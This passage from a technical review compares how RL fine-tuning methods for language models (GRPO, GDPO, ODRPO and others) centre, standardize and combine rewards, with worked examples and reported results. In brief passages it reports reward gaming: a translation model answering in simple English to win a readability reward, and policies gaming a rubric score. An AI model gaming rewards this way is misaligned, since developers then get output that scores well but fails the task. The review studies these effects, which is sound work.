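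They think this imbalance causes what they call template collapse, in which the policy's reasoning still varies between attempts but no longer depends on the prompt. To prevent this, they rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance, keep the top ones until they account for a set share of the total, and skip the rest.

If near-ties are the problem, this filter should help less when training only centres the rewards, because near-tied rewards are already small after centring. The results loosely fit this prediction. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks, the filter raised peak success by an average of 2.9 points for DAPO and 0.8 points for Dr. GRPO, which centres rewards without dividing by their standard deviation. For GRPO, the four changes average 2.4 points, although the paper's table lists the average as 3.7.

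Standardizing may have helped on one of the four tasks. On FrozenLake, a navigation game on slippery ground, GRPO peaked at 70.9% and Dr. GRPO without the filter at 23.2%. The two were within a point of each other on the other three tasks. FrozenLake's rewards are either 0 or 1, so near-ties can't explain the gap. It may come from the smaller steps that result from centring without standardizing, or from the length term that Dr. GRPO also drops.

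The FrozenLake results also show that a wide spread isn't always informative. When Wang and colleagues made the ground more slippery, the filter kept its advantage up to 50% randomness and lost it at 80% and above. With that much randomness, a mix of successes and failures on a prompt reveals little about which attempts were better. Centring has the same weakness because it gives the largest updates to the groups with the widest spread, whatever caused that spread.

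Amplifying small gaps can also help. Dividing by the standard deviation restores differences that a judge has compressed into a narrow range of scores. And late in training, when most answers are good, small gaps may be all the model has left to learn from. So the choice to divide depends on whether close scores usually mean that the answers are similar in quality or that the judge uses a narrow range. A developer can't tell which from the scores alone, and would need to have the same answers judged several times to check whether the small gaps persist.

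Weng and colleagues ran a similar test of their code checks. They took 100 prompts, kept 16 fixed answers to each, and scored every group ten times. The sign of an answer's advantage flipped between scorings 18.6% of the time without the code checks and 11.8% of the time with them. Dividing by the standard deviation can't cause these flips, because it never changes a sign, but it does change how strongly the policy is pushed in a direction that might reverse if the answers were scored again. The selected answers all differed in how many explicit requirements they met, so signs may well flip more often in groups with subtler differences.

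### Tests with learned and graded rewards

Li and colleagues ran the clearest test of dividing by the standard deviation on a graded reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user requests, with eight answers per prompt and scores from a learned reward model. With such scores, a gap of 2 between two answers predicts that the higher-scoring one wins 88% of comparisons, while a gap of 0.1 predicts only 52%. Standardization can give both gaps the same effect on training.

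They ran the comparison with three rewards. One is the quality score alone. The other two multiply that score by how much an answer differs from the rest of its group. One of these measures the difference in four-word phrases, and the other uses a trained classifier to measure the difference in meaning. GPT-4o picked the winners for the two win rates in the table. The last column is the average number of different answers the model gives when it gets the same prompt repeatedly.

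| Reward | Divided by the standard deviation? | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × new phrases | Yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Quality × new phrases | No | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × new meaning | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
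| Quality × new meaning | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Leaving out the division improved eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was a 0.9-point drop on creative writing, well within the error margin of about ±3 points. The biggest effect was on variety. The model gave 5.28 distinct answers before training, and only the run that rewarded new meanings without the division maintained that variety.

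The reward model that supplied the scores wasn't used to evaluate the results, so the gains are less likely to come from exploiting its errors. But each row seems to be a single training run, and the margins only account for uncertainty from the choice of test questions. The experiment also doesn't show that noise is the cause, because removing the division changes the weight of every prompt. A run with artificially added noise would have tested the explanation more directly.

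Dividing by the standard deviation made almost no difference on math problems with rewards of 0 and 1. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 competition-style problems and tested it on four competition sets. Average accuracy was 23.4% with the division and 23.5% without it, and the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 tries was 53.4% either way. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise-free rewards. A simpler explanation is that, with eight answers per problem and a correctness check, the division can change the relative weight of groups with both right and wrong answers by a factor of at most about 1.5.

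Weng and colleagues tested the division on the kind of reward that the opening example describes, a mix of rubric, overall grade and code checks. Instead of dividing, they multiplied every centred score by 6:

A = 6 × (r − group mean)

Multiplying each score's difference from the group mean by a fixed factor of 6 keeps advantages at roughly their usual size, while still giving larger advantages to groups whose scores are more spread out. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 become −3, 0 and +3, while scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 become −0.3, 0 and +0.3. Groups with a standard deviation below 1/6 have less influence than they would under standardization, and groups above 1/6 have more.

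Weng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model both ways. The two runs looked alike at first, but the one with the fixed factor later improved faster, both in training reward and on the instruction-following test IFEval, and reached a higher peak. You would expect that timing if near-ties become more common as answers improve. But they did only one run of each kind, with a weaker judge than in their main experiments, and they call the comparison a diagnostic.

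The evidence on graded rewards is thin, but it counts more clearly against dividing by the standard deviation than the evidence on correctness checks does. I expect the effect to depend a lot on the judge, but none of these papers varied only the judge.

### A score that rewards honest probabilities

Rain doesn't make a 70% forecast of rain right or wrong, so the reward for training a policy to forecast must depend on both the stated probability and the outcome. A common choice is the logarithmic score, which is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, where p is the stated probability. Another is the Brier score, which is based on the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome.

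Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that reporting the true probabilities earns a higher average score than any other report, whatever those probabilities are (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *ALPHABET*). If the true chance is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns an average logarithmic score of −0.61, while stating 0.5 earns −0.69 and stating 0.9 earns −0.76. Computing such a reward requires only the forecast and the eventual outcome, not the true chance.

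The rule balances frequent small gains against rare large losses. Stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 scores slightly better when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't. Honesty gives the best expected score only if training preserves the sizes of those gains and losses.

### Why the division favors overconfidence

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7 and the policy sometimes states 0.7 and sometimes 0.9. All forecasts in a group concern the same event, so the same outcome determines all their scores. The table shows the 0.9 forecast's score minus the 0.7 forecast's score in a group with equal numbers of each.

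| Outcome | Chance | Score for 0.7 | Score for 0.9 | Lead of 0.9, centring alone | Lead of 0.9, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.25 | +2 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.3 | −1.20 | −2.30 | −1.10 | −2 |
| Average | | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.15 | +0.80 |

Centring alone still favors the honest forecast. Standardization makes the large loss from overconfidence the same size as the small gain, and because the gain comes more often, the policy learns to output 0.9. Standardization then favors 0.99 over 0.9 for the same reason.

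Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive the general version. Let q be the true chance, and let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of the policy's scores when the event happens and when it doesn't. In large groups, the division weights the first case by 1/σ₁ and the second by 1/σ₀. Ye and colleagues show that the policy then learns as if the true chance were

q̃ = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀)

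In the example, σ₁ is 0.13 and σ₀ is 0.55, so q̃ is 0.91. If the two standard deviations are equal, q̃ equals q and standardizing causes no distortion. They are equal for a policy that spreads its forecasts evenly between 0 and 1, so the distortion starts only once the policy has learned to favor some forecasts over others.

From there it feeds on itself. When the forecasts cluster around some value c, σ₁ and σ₀ are in the ratio (1 − c) to c, and the formula becomes

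q̃ / (1 − q̃) = q / (1 − q) × c / (1 − c)

The policy's target odds are the true odds times its current odds. If the true chance is 0.7, the target is always 2.33 times the current odds. Training therefore pulls a policy that correctly states 0.7 toward 0.84, then toward 0.93, and continues toward 1 without stabilizing. If the true chance is below one half, training pulls the forecasts toward 0 in the same way. The Brier score gives the same formula, so switching between the two rules doesn't help.

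### Forecasting gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on artificial data, with 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own random rate of yes answers, and the policy chose one of 99 probabilities for each category. After training with GRPO, the policy stated 0.01 for every category with a rate below one half and 0.99 for every category with a rate above it.

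They then trained Qwen3-4B on a real problem, predicting whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in a cell. The outcomes came from a large published experiment, and the test used genes the model hadn't seen in training. The model gave four forecasts per question, and the reward was the logarithmic score.

The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The ranking score is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher forecast than a random negative one.

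| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, genes | Ranking score, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO, centring alone | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| Leave-one-out baseline | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

The error of 0.239 is almost exactly what we would expect from complete overconfidence. If rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the categories with rates above one half average 0.75, so a forecast of 0.99 is too high by 0.24.

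Accuracy hardly differs, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The ranking score drops a little, because a policy that assigns 0.99 to every likely event no longer separates a 60% case from a 90% case.

Clipping doesn't cause the distortion, since results on the artificial data were nearly the same with one update per batch as with ten clipped updates. The gene result shows GRPO at its worst because Bereket and Leskovec deliberately evaluated a late version to see where training leads. GRPO's validation score began to fall early, so stopping early would have limited the damage.

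### Forecasting world events

Many real questions have more than two possible outcomes. Ye and colleagues extend the formula to them by dividing each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. Forecasts become too extreme when the likelier outcomes have the smaller standard deviations, but standardizing can also change which outcome the policy rates most likely. If the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the standard deviations are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the policy would aim for 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30, and so favor the second outcome over the first. Centring alone leaves the target unchanged for any number of outcomes.

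They tested the division on GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. The model searches and reads an archive of dated news articles, then assigns a probability to each outcome of a question from the prediction market Polymarket. One pair of runs used the Brier score as the reward and another used the logarithmic score, and the runs within each pair differed only in the division. The table gives the results after 39 training steps, on 3,188 forecasts about 230 later events. The Brier loss runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

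| Reward | Divided by the standard deviation? | Brier loss (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Before training, the model's Brier loss was 0.731, and assigning every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. Training with the division made the forecasts worse, and in one run slightly worse than equal probabilities. The same amount of training without the division improved them.

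Invalid forecasts, which count as the worst possible loss, explain roughly half of the gap in the Brier pair and none of it in the logarithmic pair. When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both runs, the gains from dropping the division were still statistically significant for both rewards. The share of questions on which the outcome the model rated most likely came true didn't differ significantly. The division mostly hurt calibration, and in these runs it made the forecasts overconfident.

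The theory assumes that all forecasts in a group rest on the same evidence, but here each of the 16 attempts ran its own searches and could find different articles. A group's scores therefore differ partly because some attempts found better evidence, which the formula doesn't account for. Each setting also had only one training run, so the significance tests account for the choice of questions but not for random variation between training runs.

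## Should several criteria be standardized before or after they are added up?

A reward often combines several scores, such as a correctness check and a length limit, or the ten criteria of a rubric. GRPO adds up the weighted scores and then standardizes the total within the group. Some newer methods standardize each score within the group first and then add the results. With centring alone the order doesn't matter, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. It matters once training divides by a standard deviation:

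adding first: A = [w₁(r₁ − m₁) + … + w_K(r_K − m_K)] / σ_total

standardizing first: A = w₁(r₁ − m₁)/σ₁ + … + w_K(r_K − m_K)/σ_K

Here r_k is an answer's score on criterion k, w_k is the criterion's weight, and m_k and σ_k are the group's mean and standard deviation on that criterion. σ_total is the standard deviation of the weighted totals.

### One group, both ways

Suppose two criteria have equal weight, and four answers meet them as follows.

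| Answer | Correct | Right format | Total | Adding first | Standardizing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.73 | +1.58 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.73 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |

Adding the scores first gives B, C and D the same advantage, although B solved the problem and the other two didn't. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, states the general rule that when scores are added first, responses in a group with the same weighted total get the same advantage, even if their individual scores differ.

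Standardizing first does separate the tied answers, but here it ranks the correct one last. Three of the four answers have the right format and only two are correct, so the standard deviations are 0.43 for format and 0.5 for correctness. Dividing by them makes format worth 2.31 and correctness worth 2. The tie was arguably what the author asked for, since equal weights make the two criteria count equally. An author who wants correctness to count for more can give it a higher weight.

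### What happens to the author's weights

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights that training effectively applies. The table also includes centring alone for comparison.

| Method | What one point on criterion k is worth |
|---|---|
| Centring alone | w_k on every prompt |
| Adding first, then standardizing | w_k/σ_total, so proportions stay intact but the size varies by prompt |
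| Standardizing first, then adding | w_k/σ_k, so even the proportions vary by prompt |

In the insulin rubric from earlier, safety monitoring has a weight of 7 and the fear of needles a weight of 6. If eight of 16 answers cover monitoring and 15 address the fear, standardizing first turns these weights into 14 and 24.8. The fear of needles now counts 1.8 times as much as monitoring, although the rubric's author gave it less weight. The result is the same if only one answer addresses the fear, because the spread is equally small. A criterion that all answers meet, or all miss, has no effect in either order.

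The distortion can be much larger with graded criteria. In one of Olaleye and colleagues' experiments, a length reward could vary only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among answers that passed a basic check. Standardizing it separately gives these small differences the same spread as the differences in accuracy.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, describe the effect of adding first as a single scaling factor that all answers in the group share. That factor preserves the weights' proportions, but it can cancel a weight completely. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.25, and all 16 answers to a prompt are correct but one is too long. Only length varies, so the score differences and σ_total both contain the factor 0.25. It cancels when one is divided by the other, and the long answer gets −3.87 whatever the weight. Standardizing first gives it a quarter of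 that, −0.97, so the weight on length still limits how much this prompt counts compared with prompts where correctness varies.

Each order preserves a different meaning of a weight. If a weight is an exchange rate between criteria, as in a rubric that awards 7 points for one thing and 6 for another, adding first preserves that rate within a prompt. If a weight is a criterion's share of influence on the update, standardizing first comes closer to preserving that share. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the second meaning when it says that each reward contributes in proportion to its weight under the standardize-first setting in TRL, a popular training library.

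The second meaning makes most sense for scores without a common scale. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with separate rewards for accuracy and readability. Readability scores varied more, so they dominated the total. One model trained with GRPO learned to answer in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. When the researchers standardized each reward separately, GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's in 68.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% under GRPO and 42.6% with centring alone. A higher weight on accuracy might also have helped, but the developer would have had to find the right weight by trial and error.

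### GDPO on tools, math and code

The best-known method of this kind is Nvidia's GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization). It standardizes each reward within the group, adds the weighted results, then standardizes the sums over the whole batch. The last step keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards, and some runs failed to converge without it.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that GRPO erases useful distinctions. In a group of two answers, GRPO gives the better one the same advantage whether it leads by one yes-or-no reward or two, while GDPO gives it twice the advantage for leading by two. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation also doubles the advantage, so this example is an argument against dividing the total by its standard deviation, but it doesn't by itself support dividing each reward by its own.

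Another of the paper's examples is wrong. Three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so all the totals are 1 and GRPO gives no update. The paper claims that GDPO would give nonzero advantages. But each answer's second score is 1 minus its first, so its two standardized scores are exact opposites and add up to zero when the rewards are weighted equally.

The experiments covered three tasks. For tool use, where a model has to call the right function with the right arguments, the rewards were correctness from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1. The math rewards were for a correct answer and a length of at most 4,000 tokens. The coding rewards were the share of tests passed and a length reward that only fully correct programs could earn. Some coding runs added a third reward for code that runs without errors. In the table, a missed secondary goal means the wrong format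 for tool use and excessive length for math and coding. The coding figures are averages over four test sets.

| Training | Accuracy or tests passed, GRPO | GDPO | Secondary goal missed, GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, 1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 19.3% |
| Tool use, 3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| AIME math, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME math, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
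| AIME math, Qwen3-4B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Coding, two rewards | 60.9% | 63.4% | 12.3% | 12.1% |
| Coding, three rewards | 61.9% | 62.0% | 15.5% | 12.1% |

The tool-use results are averages over five runs. GDPO's best math results were on AIME. Across all five math benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate in ten of 15 comparisons, tied in one and less accurate in four, but it kept more answers within the length limit in all 15. The effective weights could explain this pattern. The policies learned to meet the length limit within about 100 steps. Because few answers exceeded it after that, standardizing length separately gave each of those answers more weight.

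Centring alone reached 29.3% accuracy on tool use, close to GRPO's, but none of its answers had the right format. A likely reason is that correctness spans six points and format only one. Centring keeps that ratio on every prompt, whereas GRPO gives format a full-sized update whenever the answers differ only in format. A larger weight on format might fix this, but it would need testing.

When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 in math, the share of overlong answers hardly changed under either method. It clearly rose on AIME only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, and it also stops a short wrong answer from outscoring a long correct one. With that rule, the 7B model reached 57.7% on AIME under GDPO and 53.3% under GRPO, although more answers exceeded the length limit (12.3% and 29.2%, respectively).

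Other teams found smaller differences. Hu and colleagues trained four coding models with seven rewards each. Averaged over four benchmarks, GRPO and GDPO scored within 0.2 points of each other on the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points on the largest. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-use runs, held-out accuracy was 47.9% for GRPO and 47.4% for GDPO with two rewards, and 51.9% and 51.6% with four. With three rewards, GDPO led 44.6% to 39.7%, but GRPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across runs. GDPO's advantage therefore seems to depend on which rewards are combined.

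### Splitting one grade into thresholds

A single grade from 1 to 10 can also become several criteria. ODRPO (Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization), whose measurements of judge noise came up earlier, replaces the grade with yes-or-no questions: is it at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10? A 7 passes six of these nine thresholds. ODRPO standardizes each threshold within the group and adds the results:

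A = sum over k of ([r ≥ k] − μ_k) / σ_k

The bracket is 1 if the grade r is at least k and 0 otherwise, μ_k is the share of answers that pass threshold k, and σ_k is √(μ_k(1 − μ_k)). A threshold that every answer passes or every answer fails contributes nothing.

This preserves much of the size of a grade point, which GRPO discards. If seven of eight answers get a 6, GRPO gives the remaining answer +2.65 whether it gets a 7 or a 10. Under ODRPO, a 7 passes one extra threshold and gets +2.65, while a 10 passes four and gets +10.6. With eight answers, the standard deviation of any threshold that only some of them pass is between 0.33 and 0.5, so each grade point is worth between 2 and 3.02. ODRPO is therefore close to subtracting the mean grade and multiplying by a constant.

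Patel and colleagues designed ODRPO to limit the damage from misjudged answers. Suppose four answers get a 4 and four get a 6, and then the judge mistakenly raises one of the 6s to 10. Under GRPO, the outlier increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the gap in advantage between a 4 and a 6 from 2 to 1.03. Under ODRPO, that gap stays at 4 because the error affects only the thresholds from 7 to 10. But ODRPO rewards the misjudged answer relatively more, giving it +12.6, which is about three times the gap between a 4 and a 6, compared with a little over twice the gap under GRPO.

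The main versions also weight the thresholds. One, Gini, gives more weight to higher thresholds and to those that about half the answers pass. Another, Gini-Med, does the same but also gives less weight to thresholds below the group's median. Patel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on general user requests, with eight answers per request, and tested it on factual grounding, conversation and instruction following.

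| Method | Average of three tests | Relative gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.9% | |
| ODRPO, equal weights | 47.8% | 1.9% |
| ODRPO, Gini | 47.5% | 1.2% |
| ODRPO, Gini-Med | 48.1% | 2.5% |

These gains are between 0.6 and 1.2 percentage points, reported without error margins. On Qwen3-4B, the gains were 1.3% for Gini and 1.5% for Gini-Med. Equal weights did better than Gini, so the weighting schemes don't clearly explain the improvement. The comparison also lacks a run with centring and batch scaling, which would preserve the size of grade differences without thresholds.

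### Why GRPO has no single objective for graded scores

With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO approximately maximizes the average of arcsin √p, where p is the probability of answering a prompt correctly. Patel and colleagues show that with three or more reward values, there is generally no such function. They check whether the average update could be the gradient of a single function, and find that it can't be for groups of two answers graded 1, 2 or 3.

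A shorter argument covers groups of any size. If training followed an objective, the total increase in that objective from one policy to another would be the same by every route. One route from a policy that always earns a 1 to a policy that always earns a 3 goes directly, so its groups contain only 1s and 3s. Another goes through a policy that always earns a 2, so its groups contain 1s and 2s, then 2s and 3s. Group standardization erases the size of the gap between two values, so all three moves produce the same increase, c. The total is therefore c by the direct route and 2c by the other, so training can't be following an objective.

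With centring, the direct route and the detour both climb by 2, the detour in two steps of 1. ODRPO is also consistent, because the direct route crosses two thresholds at once and climbs 2c. In large groups, the equal-weight version of ODRPO maximizes the sum of arcsin √P_k over the thresholds, where P_k is the probability of a grade of at least k.

GRPO can still improve a policy without such an objective, but its average update is not guaranteed to raise any fixed measure of quality. ODRPO's guarantee is also limited, since Patel and colleagues acknowledge that it does not hold with either Gini-Med or the final standardization over the batch. Gini-Med had the best average, and the experiments used the batch step.

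### Adding a rubric to a correctness check

A rubric can judge the reasoning behind an answer that a program has already marked right or wrong. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge check individual steps in 1,000 math solutions. In solutions with a correct answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% were right. A single reward for the whole solution raises or lowers the probability of all its steps together, whether they are right or wrong.

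Their method, SRaR, computes two advantages and adds them:

1. It standardizes an outcome reward, which is 90% correctness and 10% format, over all answers to the prompt.
2. A judge assigns each rubric item to a reasoning step. SRaR adds up the points for each step, standardizes them against the same-numbered step in the other answers, and applies the result only to that step's tokens.

The rubric awards up to 0.8 points for standard good practice and up to 1.0 for exceptional insights, and deducts up to 1.0 for known errors. These budgets keep a long list of items from dominating a short one. Standardizing removes part of their meaning, because if the answers differ at some step only in good practice, a budget of 8 would produce the same advantages as a budget of 0.8.

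Xie and colleagues keep the two parts separate so that noise in the rubric can't distort the comparison of outcomes. A higher rubric score still raises the second term, so the formula doesn't support their further conclusion that a policy can no longer raise its overall advantage by gaming the rubric. Repetitive self-correction on the 2025 AIME problems fell from 48.1% of answers with Rubrics as Rewards to 26.5% with their system. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks was 3.57 points higher with Qwen3-8B and 2.75 points higher with Qwen3-32B. These gains come from the whole system, including the judgments of individual steps, so they don't show what separate standardization contributes.

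*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) standardizes criteria before combining them. It switches off any criterion that hardly varies and leaves that criterion's weight unused instead of redistributing it to the others. It then combines the criteria that test the same capability using fixed weights, and averages the capabilities equally. The equal average overrides some of the rubric author's priorities. For example, if eight criteria test accuracy and one tests clarity, clarity accounts for half of the combined score. The full system, which also prompts the policy to practice its weakest capability, scored up to 7.6 points higher on science questions than reinforcement learning that ignored the rubric's structure.

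### Influence that the weights don't control

Criteria often overlap, and a weighted sum then counts what they share more than once, whether training standardizes them before or after adding them up. Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct this by transforming the standardized scores to remove their correlation. With weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, and a correlation of 0.98 between the two rewards, their correction changes the weights to 2.94 and −2.01, so training penalizes good formatting. In a math experiment with these weights, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. Olaleye and colleagues recommend merging criteria that measure nearly the same thing.

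The judge also affects how much each criterion counts, even before any standardization. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that express their confidence in each criterion as a continuous score. For each criterion, it measures the gap between the average scores of answers that meet it and answers that don't. For one judge, this gap averaged 22 points with a standard deviation of about 9, so criteria with equal weights moved the total by very different amounts.

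Equalizing the gaps mostly made rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale every criterion to the same gap, the share of groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. A small gap often means that the judge can barely tell whether an answer meets the criterion, and dividing by that gap amplifies the judge's errors.

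## How do newer methods restore the absolute scale, or drop it altogether?

Developers unhappy with group standardization have gone in two directions. Some keep more of the fixed scale by setting the scaling constants before training, tracking how well the policy usually does on each prompt, or using raw pass rates to decide what to train on. Others doubt that absolute scores mean much, especially for writing and advice, and train on rankings or comparisons instead.

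### Scaling constants frozen before training

A reward that combines rubric items with a learned reward model's score needs a way to convert between their scales. GDPO recomputes this conversion for every group, so it changes from prompt to prompt. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets it once for the whole run. This Alibaba system uses many rewards, some yes-or-no and some unbounded, to train a model to answer medical questions.

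Before reinforcement learning starts, the policy answers a large set of validation prompts, and the team records the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of each reward. Every later score r_k becomes

(r_k − μ_k) / σ_k, cut off at −5 and +5

Suppose rubric scores start with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and training keeps using these two constants to rescale them. A score of 0.8 counts as +1 on every prompt and at every step. If the policy later averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the rescaled scores average +1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Recomputing the constants on each batch would reset the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, which would hide the improvement.

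Most of this information doesn't reach the update. The system adds up the weighted scores and passes the total to GRPO, which removes the level by subtracting the group's average. If GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, the effect of a given difference in the total varies by prompt. Only the rate at which one reward trades off against another stays fixed. With a single reward, freezing the constants would change nothing apart from the cutoff, because standardizing cancels any fixed rescaling.

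Xu and colleagues do use the level to set the weights. They multiply each reward's weight by e^(α × shortfall), where the shortfall is how far the batch's average rescaled score is below a target. With α = 1 and a target of 1.5, a reward that starts at 0 has its weight multiplied by about 4.5, and the factor falls to 1 once the policy reaches the target. This rule depends on the frozen constants because scores standardized on the current batch always average 0, which would keep the factor at 4.5.

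The rubric part of the system also uses a fixed reference level. Several strong models answer the same prompt, and the part of a score above their average score is multiplied by a factor. If the average is 0.6 and the factor is 2, a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and a score of 0.7 becomes 0.8. Centring can't undo this, because a gap of 0.1 stays 0.1 below the reference but becomes 0.2 above it. But if all the answers in a group lie above the reference, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor.

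In a blind comparison on 100 hard cases, senior physicians judged the system against a simpler version that adjusted the weights to make every reward contribute equally. They preferred the system's answers 32 times and the simpler version's 15 times, with 53 ties. The system's answers contained 9 severe errors, and the simpler version's contained 21. Both versions used the frozen constants, so the result is some evidence about the weighting rule but doesn't isolate the effect of freezing.

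### A baseline remembered for each prompt

GRPO estimates a prompt's average reward from the current group and then forgets it. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, keep a running estimate for every prompt instead, so the policy needs to write only one answer per prompt at each step. The estimate comes from two discounted counts, a for right answers and b for wrong ones. After each new reward r of 1 or 0,

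a ← ρa + r, b ← ρb + (1 − r), v = a / (a + b)

The forgetting factor ρ lies between 0.875 and 0.96, a memory of roughly 8 to 25 answers. It is lower when the policy has changed more since the prompt was last used. The algorithm estimates the starting value of v from eight answers per prompt, generated before training. The advantage is r minus the old value of v, and the algorithm then standardizes the advantages over the whole batch.

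For example, a prompt with a = 6 and b = 2 has a v of 0.75. With ρ at 0.875, a right answer gets +0.25 and raises v to 0.78, while a wrong answer gets −0.75 and lowers v to 0.66. Eight right answers in a row would each produce an update here, but in GRPO they would form a group that produces no update. In Xu and Ding's comparison, the share of GRPO's answers in such groups rose from about 60% to more than 80%.

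This method restores the unit within each batch, because every prompt's advantages are divided by the same number. It doesn't restore the level in the update, since a right answer still gets a larger advantage on a hard prompt than on an easy one, and subtracting v leaves the average update unchanged because v doesn't depend on the new answer. The level is still available in the stored values of v, which developers can compare across prompts.

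Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with access to a Python interpreter, using 2,048 answers per step for both their method and GRPO. On five competition sets, single answers were right 56.0% of the time with their method, 55.7% with GRPO, and 48.1% before training. The two methods' results are nearly equal, and GRPO did better on two of the five sets. The difference was larger for the majority vote of 32 answers, which was right 63.8% of the time with their method and 60.4% with GRPO.

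Three ablations on AIME 2025 test the baseline. Accuracy dropped severely when the baseline was removed. The policy also did worse when the baseline was computed only once, before training, or had no starting estimates. None of the ablations removes the batch scaling, so its contribution is unknown.

The paper also simulates how long it takes to collect answers when some attempts are slow. Collecting three groups of eight took 486 seconds, because each group has to wait for its slowest attempt. Collecting single answers took 112 seconds, but that procedure started 48 attempts and kept the first 24 to finish. A real run that did this would rarely train on slow attempts, which might include those needed to solve hard problems.

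*SuperFlow* (2025) uses the same kind of tracker for image generators, again with faster forgetting when the policy has changed more.

Standardizing over the batch can change the sign of an advantage. If the policy improves faster than the tracker follows, the average advantage in a batch is positive, say 0.05. A right answer on a prompt with v = 0.97 then has an advantage of +0.03 before the algorithm subtracts that average and −0.02 after. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) warns about such sign changes in PPO, where a value model supplies the baseline, and removes batch standardization.

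The paper's other reason is that advantages shrink as the policy masters the training problems. Batch scaling divides them by an ever smaller number, which turns small advantages, including much estimation error, back into full-sized updates. Without the division, an advantage of 0.01 stays at 0.01, so the unit is the same across training steps as well as across prompts. In the paper's comparison, removing the standardization left the training reward about the same and improved accuracy on AIME 2025.

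### Pass rates outside the update

A developer can also leave the update alone and use raw pass rates to choose the prompts. Xu and Ding draw each prompt with a probability proportional to

√(v(1 − v)) + 0.05

This weight is about 0.55 for a prompt with a 50% pass rate and 0.15 for one with a 1% pass rate, so training samples the first prompt about 3.7 times as often. The constant 0.05 ensures that every prompt can still be sampled.

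Choosing prompts this way changes what training maximizes, but it doesn't restore the level or the unit of the advantages. Okonkwo and colleagues showed that a sampling rule acts like a weight on each prompt. Xu and Ding's rule gives extra weight to prompts of medium difficulty, which is the opposite of what GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. They didn't test the rule separately, so its share of their gain is unknown. For comparison, Okonkwo and colleagues' rule gained 2.2 points.

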